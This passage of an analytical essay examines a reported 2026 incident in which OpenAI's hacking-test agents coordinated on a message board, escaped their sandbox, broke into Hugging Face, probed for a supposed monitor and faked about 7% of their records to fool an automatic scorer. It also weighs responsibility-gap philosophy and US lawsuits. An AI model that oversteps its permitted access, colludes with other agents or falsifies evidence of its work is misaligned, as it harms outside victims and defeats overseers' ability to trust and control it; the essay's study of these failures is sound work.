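Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden strings without hacking anything. They could have submitted these and passed. But they had read in their instructions that other methods would fail, and they concluded from the research paper on ExploitGym that a second program would read the record of their actions and disqualify cheats. OpenAI had not installed such a program, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool it, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

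They also learned to falsify their records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the records they examined contained faked results, in which a command appeared to produce one output when the agent had arranged another. All the fakes the researchers noticed were small trials, and the agents that explained their reasons wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. But this is a more serious form of the problem Amodei raised about testing, because the agents were altering the evidence itself.

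On the component view, the agents were a controller with a wrong process model, because they expected a check that nobody was going to make. If they had known this, they would probably have submitted the calculated strings and left Hugging Face alone, but they would still have cheated, just more quietly. The episode also supports the claim that agents respond to safeguards, since expecting a check led them to go beyond ordinary cheating and look for ways to defeat the check.

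According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many already believed their tasks had no solution. An analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' past attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for around 60% and solutions or past attempts for roughly 30%. The two aims overlap, because a record of someone else's attempt might reveal both a solution and how the scorer worked. But the difference matters for prevention. If the agents wanted solutions, OpenAI could have protected Hugging Face by making sure none were stored there, but agents curious about the scorer might have broken in anyway.

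These classifications are fairly rough. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and the researchers could not rule out that these AI readers had lied. The finding that the agents being studied knew they were out of bounds came from only 10 to 30 records.

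OpenAI also set the dates the investigation could cover and could remove confidential information from the published account. The researchers could not run the research model themselves, and they did not examine its training or OpenAI's response to the warnings. They took no payment, but they used around $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions but say that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. They have good evidence of what the agents wrote and did, but much weaker evidence of how common any particular motive was.

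### How training rewarded the behaviour

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, suspected early on that the key to what went wrong was that the behaviour began in a training run. OpenAI's report supports him. OpenAI searched its records of the research model's training and found that agents had increasingly probed and exploited the systems around them, especially when the tools they expected were missing or broken. They also cheated more. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as those sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

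In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the original and copied it. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, though the site had no setting for this. It gave itself full control of the computer and changed the time directly. Both agents received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future.

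People who hold the separate-category view can cite this evidence because it places the tendency in the model. By July the research model had learned to treat a missing tool as a reason to explore, and it still had that habit when it took a test in which at least a fifth of the tasks had no honest solution. In the newsletter article *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, thezvi concludes that better infrastructure and safeguards will not be enough unless developers also fix training.

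A defender of the component view will answer that OpenAI designed the tasks, set the rewards and failed to notice what it was rewarding. That makes OpenAI responsible for the habit, but anyone who uses the model later still needs to know about it.

### The hundredfold drop

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It compared the sparse instructions it uses for research models with the instructions and surrounding software of its products. The rate could be more than a hundred times lower with the product setup. OpenAI reports this result once for ChatGPT's setup and once, as a preliminary finding, for the setup of Codex, its coding tool.

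This is about the strongest evidence the component view could have. When OpenAI changed the setting, the harm nearly disappeared. The company also says that a reviewing model it offers to Codex users would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

But the new instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds without preventing it from leaving them, so they work by changing what it chooses to do. An advocate of the separate-category view can therefore describe the same result as a measurement of propensity. The advocate can add that the ExploitGym agents already had an instruction to use only the specified flaw and ignored it. Explaining why one instruction failed and another succeeded requires studying the model.

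A hundredfold drop is also less reassuring when many agents run at once. It would reduce the 1,200 agents on the message board to about 12. A single agent started the main board, and more than 50 others joined it within a few hours. Twelve agents scattered among tens of thousands might never have found one another, or one of them might have been enough to start a board that others joined. We can't tell which is more likely from a rate measured on agents working alone.

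It is also unclear how far the result applies to the model that caused most of the harm. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and it had withdrawn the research model by 25 July. It doesn't report the starting rate or the number of runs. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments.

OpenAI similarly says that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may well be true, but staff received alerts on 27 June and 5 July and let the tests continue or resume. OpenAI now expects teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, and this rule may matter more than the additional alerts.

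### Security incident, misalignment or rogue agents

OpenAI's description of the event changed over five weeks. On 21 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The company's first statement, which Common Dreams quotes, used the phrase "a new kind of security incident". In August, after a pause in training, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", which thezvi takes as confirmation that the models themselves were a large part of the problem. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

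The label seems to have affected how OpenAI responded. On 5 July its responders had treated the takeover of Artifactory as a normal security problem, so they closed the holes, told the software's maker about the flaw and put the system back into service. These steps didn't address the agents' persistent attempts to get in. OpenAI has since concluded that such behaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incident, and it is adding a separate procedure for misalignment. The company has thus adopted the practical version of the separate-category view. It has also tightened its networks and monitoring, which is consistent with the view of experts quoted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) that the incident had exposed gaps in security and monitoring as well as in alignment.

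Nguyen and colleagues object to "misaligned" almost as much as to "rogue". They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions and that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that machines going rogue was the wrong story and a distraction. Newport, a computer scientist, thinks there was no rogue agent, because these systems are built to get round restrictions and hack into servers. He thinks the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness.

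Newport is right that the agents used the hacking skills OpenAI asked for, but wrong about what the assignment covered. OpenAI asked them to hack particular programs in a particular way, and the agents' own notes show that they understood the difference between that and breaking into Hugging Face.

On the other side, *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the think tank FAI, defends the phrase "gone rogue" because the agents entered Hugging Face's network without any human's knowledge or approval. That is true of the break-in, though OpenAI's staff did know about earlier unauthorised internet access. The commentary also points out that the models never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could therefore stop them, and did so within hours of deciding to on 19 July, but it had failed to confine them. Nguyen and colleagues state that there is no evidence that the agents could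 not be controlled. That is true if control means stopping the agents, but the failed repair of 6 July counts against it if control also means confining them.

The writers who stress the agents' autonomy have not been lenient with OpenAI. IAPS calls the event a warning shot and, like Toner, wants closer oversight of how companies use their internal models. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* treats the incident as evidence that people are losing control of AI agents, which it presents as a possible route to global catastrophe. That view gives little reason to ask less of the companies. But these writers already wanted stricter rules. A company's lawyer could use the word "rogue" to shift blame from the company to the agents, and several government inquiries are under way.

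Another phrase in OpenAI's report looks more like a defence. The report attributes the behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. At least two of the three were not unexpected, since OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and its staff had seen the messages in May and June.

### Other escapes from the same months

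Earlier incidents help show what was unusual about this one. In April, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Mythos had escaped from a sandbox and found a way to email a researcher about it. It had been told to try to escape, and IAPS notes that it did not go on to attack anyone else. In May, OpenAI said that one of its internal models had got round its sandbox to post test results publicly on GitHub, although its instructions were to post them on an internal Slack channel. In the Anthropic tests, Claude reached outside systems after the testers had wrongly told it that it had no internet access.

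An instruction explains the first of these escapes, and false information may explain much of the last. Neither explains what happened at Hugging Face, where the agents had been told not to use other methods and many of them knew that the company was outside their task. The OpenAI model that posted to GitHub is the closest match because it also disregarded an instruction, but it worked alone and published its own results. In all four cases, the developer relied on a sandbox that failed to contain the model.

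### The six predictions

The table compares the break-in with the six predictions that the two views make in their strong forms.

| Prediction about | Evidence from the break-in | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Several models in one setting | The research model supplied about 95% of the attackers and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5% | Separate-category view, weakly |
| One model in several settings | A product's instructions and software cut the rate over a hundredfold | Component view |
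| More capable models | No comparison with the tasks and supervision held fixed | Neither |
| A new safeguard | Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuild | Separate-category view |
| A repair after an accident | OpenAI shut down the research model and closed off the setting within days of each other | Neither |
| A competent person in the agent's role | Would very probably have left Hugging Face alone | Separate-category view |

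The gap between the models in the first row is hard to interpret, because OpenAI has not published how many runs each model had. Wijk and colleagues did, however, have records of 1,074 agents on the research model and 122 on Sol that had already found the message board. If Sol accounted for 5% of the 700 attackers, about 35 of its 122 agents (29%) joined the attack, compared with about 62% of the research model's. These shares are approximate, and the two groups may have had different amounts of time, so this is only weak evidence that the research model was more prone to join.

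The safeguard row also needs a qualification, because OpenAI's repair of 6 July was narrow and left the agents connected to a shared store with other flaws. OpenAI blocked their access to the store on 20 July and later removed the store from the sandbox. The agents' return after the first repair shows that they would look for another opening, but not that they would have found one in a properly sealed sandbox.

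Testing a different model in the same setting would help assess the repair row. Something like this happened by accident on 19 July, when agents running on another internal OpenAI model found keys and tools left behind by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator control of Artifactory. This gives the component view some support, because changing the model did not prevent a recurrence. But OpenAI had built both models, and the second group had the first group's keys and tools to work with.

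The substitution test is clearer for the agents than for OpenAI's staff. Professional security testers with an impossible task would have reported it or given up, and very few would have broken into another company. But many competent engineers might have let the test run on 27 June, because signs of hacking are normal in a hacking test. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to excuse. A manager who knew that the agents had been passing notes for weeks and had just seized administrator control would probably have waited. However, the leaders responsible for handling incidents apparently did not know about the notes, so equally uninformed replacements might have made the same decision.

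## Who answers for what an AI system does

If other managers with the same information would also have let OpenAI's tests resume, perhaps no individual deserves blame for the break-in at Hugging Face. The AI agents that carried it out cannot pay damages or go to prison. Some philosophers think that learning machines will increasingly cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. If they are right, people are less answerable for a harm when it came from a system's own choices.

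### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument has roughly these steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee, at least in outline, how it will behave.
2. A learning machine forms its own rules from experience and may keep changing them while it is in use.
3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot foresee or control what it will do.
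4. The machine cannot bear responsibility either.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm it causes.

Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender, and considered who could be blamed. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that never departed from their predictions would hardly be autonomous. The commanding officer accepted a risk, but the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for its choice of target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense because it cannot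 suffer. Sparrow held that an army may fight only if somebody can answer for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

Sparrow's argument is a reason not to use the machine. If a company deploys an agent and then says after an accident that nobody could have controlled it, the company accepts his premises but ignores his conclusion.

The third step is the weakest. A fire insurer can't predict which houses will burn this year, but it knows roughly how many will, and a developer can similarly measure how often a model breaks a rule without being able to predict any single run. Matthias was also writing about machines that go on learning in use. Most current language models stay fixed between updates, so a developer can test the same model that customers will use. (This helps less than it seems to when agents can leave notes for one another. OpenAI's agents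 learned from their message board how to get out, even though nobody had retrained them.)

### Blame for switching the machine on

One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that people can be to blame for deploying a machine they know to be unpredictable. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we blame the driver for the earlier decision to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces responsibility back to a time when the person still had control.

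Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen the harm at that earlier time, but the law does not require them to foresee the details. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers had left an open manhole in Edinburgh unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords accepted that nobody could have foreseen an explosion but still found the Post Office liable, because a child playing with a paraffin lamp might well get burned somehow. By this standard, OpenAI did not need to foresee stolen logins or an attack on Hugging Face in particular. Its staff knew by 7 July that agents had reached the internet and broken into an internal system, so further break-ins were a foreseeable kind of harm.

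The reply is less convincing when many people each contribute a little to the harm. At OpenAI, the training, the tests and the response to alerts all contributed to the break-in, and each person involved may have made only minor mistakes. But a company can be held responsible for its employees' combined mistakes even when no single employee deserves much blame, and courts have long made companies pay on this basis.

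It also doesn't cover people who were careful and unlucky. Suppose a hospital does everything properly, but a patient dies of a known complication that affects one in 100,000 anaesthetics. Nobody is to blame, yet few people would say that anaesthetics have created a gap in our concept of responsibility.

Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that Matthias treats responsibility as rigid when it is a flexible practice with several parts. We can ask people to explain their reasons, demand that they put things right, or revise our opinion of their character, and these don't all require the same degree of control. A manager who could not have prevented an accident may still owe the victim an explanation. Tigard thinks such practices can extend in some ways to the machines too. His point about flexibility is persuasive, but it doesn't fully answer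 Matthias, who was asking about blame and liability. A victim who receives explanations but no compensation might reasonably say that a gap remains.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) offer what seems the better diagnosis in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines*, where they argue that the real problem is a gap in control. They also deny that there is a responsibility gap. In their view, some harms caused by autonomous machines are blameless, like the death under anaesthetic, and the blame for the rest is indirect and falls on designers, manufacturers or regulators.

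They borrow the idea of guidance control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. People have it when their actions respond to reasons, meaning they would act differently given a good enough reason. A machine has only causal control, meaning its internal workings produce its behaviour. That may be enough if the machine behaves sufficiently like something responsive to reasons to keep the risk morally acceptable. If it doesn't, there is a control gap, and its builders should have closed the gap or kept the machine out of use.

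AISI's October experiment with Mythos 5 looks like a direct measurement of a control gap. A bystander's identity is a good reason not to attack, but the model attacked just as often when the evidence of that identity was clearer. On Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's account, this finding describes the model and also makes its developer responsible for more. Under their theory, though, somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about whether a control gap exists.

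### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish had the opposite worry, and argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the blame tends to fall on the nearest human. Kroll and colleagues took the term they applied to the nurse and the chatbot from this paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

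One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. One of them kept raising the nose until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to treat as valid, and it started again when the nose came down, so the correct response seemed to set off the warning. Much of the press coverage focused on pilot error. Elish points out that automation had taken over most of the pilots' work and then returned it to them at the worst possible moment, though she doesn't claim that they flew well.

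Prosecutors charged only the operator over the Uber crash in Tempe, although the NTSB had also found fault with Uber. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She is an imperfect example of a crumple zone, because she chose to watch television during the drive.

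Some experimental evidence supports the effect. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the machine less than the human. The descriptions were brief, and a jury that hears weeks of evidence may judge differently. Still, the results suggest that people do not automatically blame the machine, even when its error is clear.

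Blaming the machine and blaming the nearest human are both mistakes, and a company may benefit from either. After the July break-in, for example, OpenAI could in principle have blamed rogue agents or the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June. Both explanations are partly true, but they leave out the managers' decisions about how much internet access to allow, whom to tell about alerts and when to resume.

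### The chatbot defence and California's AB 316

Air Canada made an argument close to the responsibility-gap argument in a dispute over a few hundred dollars. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong. The airline did not give such refunds after travel, as another page on its website explained.

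In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives told customers, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, said this amounted to suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called the argument remarkable and rejected it. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, so the airline was responsible for its information, as it was for any ordinary page. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

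The tribunal never needed to find out why the chatbot gave a wrong answer. It treated the chatbot as one part of a business, which closely matches the component view. But the case was easy, because a company that tells customers something false is liable whether the words come from software or a brochure. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts, and a chatbot that gives bad information is quite different from an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers.

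California has since written the same principle into a law that covers agents. Assembly Bill 316, enacted in 2025 and in effect since January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff. They may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The law doesn't make anyone liable by itself, because the plaintiff must still prove a case under some other law. It also leaves other defences in place, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The legislature has rejected Matthias's inference from a machine's autonomy to a responsibility gap, but a defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own. It could still argue, as it did in its August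 report, that the combination of events was unexpected. The court would then have to look at what the staff had seen in May and June.

An AI system's autonomy is by itself a poor excuse for harm, because people choose to give an agent its freedom. A harm that was truly unforeseeable may be a good excuse. The two defences are hard to separate because they can rely on the same facts. A lawyer who is barred from arguing that "the agents did it" can still call an expert to explain that no model had ever behaved this way before.

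### Risky agents without intentions

Some laws make liability depend on what the person who caused the harm intended or knew. Under American law, for example, a public figure can generally win a libel case only if the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. A language model that invents a crime and attributes it to a senator has no knowledge in the legal sense, and the company that runs it may never have seen the statement. If liability requires a guilty state of mind, using AI could give companies a kind of immunity.

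In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that the law treat an AI program as an agent that acts on behalf of people and creates risks, but has no intentions of its own. Courts would judge its behaviour by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies that design, deploy and use it to those standards. The law already uses objective standards in many areas. For example, a motorist who drives dangerously is liable for a crash even if he believed he was driving well.

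Ayres and Balkin also argue that a company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. Under this rule, if a firm would be liable for an employee carelessly deleting a client's records, it would also be liable if its coding agent did the same in the same circumstances. This resembles the substitution test, but they use the comparison to set a minimum standard for the company, not to explain an accident.

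Ayres and Balkin's proposal combines parts of both views of AI risk. They agree with the component view that AI programs are technologies people use, and that responsibility rests with people. But they also find it useful to call the programs agents, because the programs' behaviour creates risks that no person specifically chose. Under their approach, no one has to settle whether the agents on OpenAI's message board "really" knew they were out of bounds.

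The approach is harder to apply to criminal law. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. If a human had done what the agents did to Hugging Face, prosecutors would have had an obvious case. But a court could not try the agents, because they are not people, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. So a version of the responsibility gap probably does exist under this law, because it requires intention. A legislature could close the gap by making it an offence to run dangerous agents recklessly, though many people would object to imprisoning engineers for carelessness.

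### Treating advanced AI as ultrahazardous

Most American claims for accidental harm depend on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Courts sometimes decide what is reasonable by comparing a precaution's cost with the expected harm it would prevent, much as the cost test for human causes does in the booking company example. A defendant who took every worthwhile precaution pays nothing, even if the accident still happens.

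Strict liability makes whoever carries out an activity pay for the harm it causes, even if they took reasonable care. It applies to activities that remain seriously dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting with dynamite. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in this group. He takes AI companies at their word that their models are increasingly good at hacking and that guardrails will always be imperfect. Under strict liability, a court would not have to work out what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the customer using it might be jointly liable, so that a victim could recover the full amount from either.

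Strict liability can also affect how often a company does something dangerous. Suppose a test of hacking agents is worth $1,000 to a developer, and even with every reasonable precaution it causes outsiders an average of $1,500 in harm. Under a negligence rule, the careful developer pays nothing and runs the test, although everyone together loses $500. Under strict liability it expects to pay $1,500, so it runs the test only if it can find a way to make it safer or more valuable. (The figures are invented.)

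Porcaro acknowledges that a court might refuse to apply the doctrine. Judges have traditionally used it for physical injury and damage to property, but the July break-in involved stolen data. The usual American test also excludes activities in common use. Using a chatbot is about as common as driving, which the law does not treat as ultrahazardous. Testing hundreds of hacking agents with their filters switched off is far less common, so a plaintiff would do better to describe the activity that narrowly.

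The larger difficulty is proving that reasonable care couldn't make the activity safe enough, since only then does it count as ultrahazardous. If a properly sealed sandbox would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, the break-in was preventable and negligence is the natural claim. Evidence for the component view therefore tends to support negligence. On the separate-category view, models will keep finding ways round whatever safeguards their developers build, and evidence of this would support strict liability. Recognising that AI systems choose their own means could then make companies liable in cases where they would otherwise have had a defence, which is the opposite of what critics of the word "rogue" fear.

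### The US inquiries

Most American officials investigating the July incident have relied on consumer-protection law, which long predates AI agents. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told the company to preserve its records and asked it to stop prompting models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show it could do so safely. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and similar laws. In his announcement he spoke of threats from "rogue AI" and also accused OpenAI of a complete lack of oversight, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two. Nguyen and colleagues report that Montana's attorney general is also investigating.

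The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is examining whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, according to an unnamed source in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. By mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, the agency confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

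Deception fits this case poorly because it punishes a company for what it told people. If a developer had openly warned that its agents might escape and attack strangers, it would have deceived nobody, and Hugging Face would have been no better off. Unfairness fits better. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This is another test that weighs harm against benefits, and it does not depend on why the agents acted as they did.

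The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has said that he avoids "anthropomorphizing of these tools". The Indian Express reports his explanation that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. That is a sensible answer for misuse, but it leaves out what people disagree about in the OpenAI case, where the company's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

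Florida's claims are broader. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June, before the break-in, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary order that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* reports that he cited the Hugging Face break-in to support the request. The break-in is an odd fit with a lawsuit about a consumer chatbot, since the research model that did most of the damage was never on sale.

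Members of Congress cannot themselves hold OpenAI liable, but they have asked questions and could use the answers to write new rules. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October, according to TechSpot. In a separate letter, Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) referred to agents "going rogue" and called for mandatory independent audits. House members asked about "potential negligence" by OpenAI in a letter that Rep. Casar's office published.

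### California's lawsuit

California went furthest. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition, which in California covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean water or safe streets. Californian cities and counties have used the same theory against makers of lead paint. It also lets the state ask a court to end a danger without showing how much each victim lost.

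Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* adds that he is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. OpenAI allegedly told his investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 incidents. Not all of the 80-plus incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

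In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". A paragraph later he alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and often take destructive and deceptive actions to complete their tasks. *Hughes v Lord Advocate* shows how these claims can both be true. OpenAI could predict that agents like these would do something harmful if it left them a way out, even though it could not predict what a particular agent would do next. Bonta uses the models' unpredictability as part of the case against the company, whereas Matthias used unpredictability as a reason not to hold people responsible.

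OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That is unlikely to be a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs had such radios at the time, but the court held that an entire industry can fall below a reasonable standard. If every lab does struggle to control its agents, that might even help someone argue that the activity is ultrahazardous.

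OpenAI may do better by arguing that it has already fixed the problem, since a public nuisance claim is partly about ending a continuing danger. Bonta anticipated this argument and cites the escape of 20 September, which happened after OpenAI had strengthened its security. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI detected that escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before people intervened.

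### Explaining the harm without excusing anyone

Nguyen and colleagues think companies would like investigators to treat liability as a new and very difficult question about why models behave as they do. They recommend starting with management's decisions, and Bonta's complaint suggests that an investigator can do this and still make full use of evidence about the models. The table gives a simplified view of how the agents' own behaviour bears on each kind of claim.

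| Kind of claim | What the claimant has to show about people | How the model's own behaviour matters |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | They failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable kind of harm | Earlier bad behaviour shows what they should have foreseen |
| Strict liability for an ultrahazardous activity | They carried out an activity that care cannot make safe | A tendency that safeguards cannot contain helps to prove the danger |
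| Deceptive practices | They misled customers | Misbehaviour can contradict their promises |
| Public nuisance | They unreasonably endangered the public | Repeated escapes are evidence of the danger |
| Criminal hacking | Somebody intended the unauthorised access | If only the agents chose it, nobody may be guilty |

In the first four rows, better evidence about the model's tendencies usually helps the claimant. An investigator who refused to discuss those tendencies for fear of personifying the software would lose some of the best evidence that the company knew what might happen. The model's choice works as an excuse only in the last row, because there the law requires a person with a particular state of mind.

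Reporting rules can excuse a company in a similar way. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth requires, among other things, that a model used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the break-in.

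The agents' faked records are an awkward case for this rule. Whether an attempt to fool an automatic scorer counts as deceiving the developer depends partly on the agents' aims. The METR and Redwood researchers could study those aims only by reading records that OpenAI chose to share. A company's duty to report an incident to the government should not depend on facts the government cannot learn until someone reports it. Arnold and Llerena would still require companies to report incidents that involve deception or loss of control, but an incident could also be reportable without either.

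In practice, explaining why an AI system caused harm can be kept separate from deciding who is to blame, and most civil law already separates them. The two become linked where a law makes a person's duty or guilt depend on somebody's intention or on the nature of the model's behaviour. The remedy is to rewrite those laws. Denying that models choose would not help, because a court applying the hacking law still could not find a person who intended the break-in.

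Public statements are harder to correct than statutes. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the incident as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed", alongside the company's promises of stronger safeguards. The phrase is accurate, but a reader may take it to mean that no human was at fault, and OpenAI has no strong reason to prevent that misunderstanding.

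Using evidence about models against their developers also gives developers a reason to gather less of it, unless the law requires them to run the tests. A negligence case is easier to win against a company that measured its model's faults and released it anyway than against one that never looked for them. OpenAI's published search of its training records, for instance, gave its critics much of their material. Strict liability reduces this problem because a developer that has to pay for the harm either way gains nothing in court from ignorance and may save money by finding the fault first.

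## How risk lists, tests and safety rules draw the line

Some rules already require developers to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. These rules usually begin with a list of risks, and whoever writes the list must decide whether to list harm from a model's own behaviour separately.

### Human, AI or other

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintains the AI Risk Repository, a list of risks compiled from other lists. For the latest version, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and coded 1,480 of them by entity, intent and timing.

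| Code | What it records | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk | AI system 42%, humans 38%, other 21% |
| Intent | Whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, the rest unclear |
| Timing | Whether the risk occurs before or after deployment | After 62%, before 13%, both or unclear 25% |

(The entity shares add up to 101% because of rounding, and one passage in the paper gives the human share as 37%.)

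The 42% is a share of the entries in risk lists, not a measure of how much harm AI systems cause. The repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is. The share also depends on which lists the team has read. An interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy gave the first shares as 51% for AI and 34% for humans. By March 2025, when the team had covered 65 frameworks, the shares were 41% for AI and 39% for humans.

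The coding also favours one side of the dispute, because it assigns each risk exactly one entity. In the example of two models in two settings, 81% of the harm in the worst case required both the persistent model and the open setting, so coding the cause as either "AI" or "human" would be wrong. The latest definition of "other" covers risks that arise from interaction between people and AI, but the team coded each risk as its source presented it, and found that the sources rarely discussed such interactions explicitly. The statistics on causes therefore depend on how the sources worded the risks.

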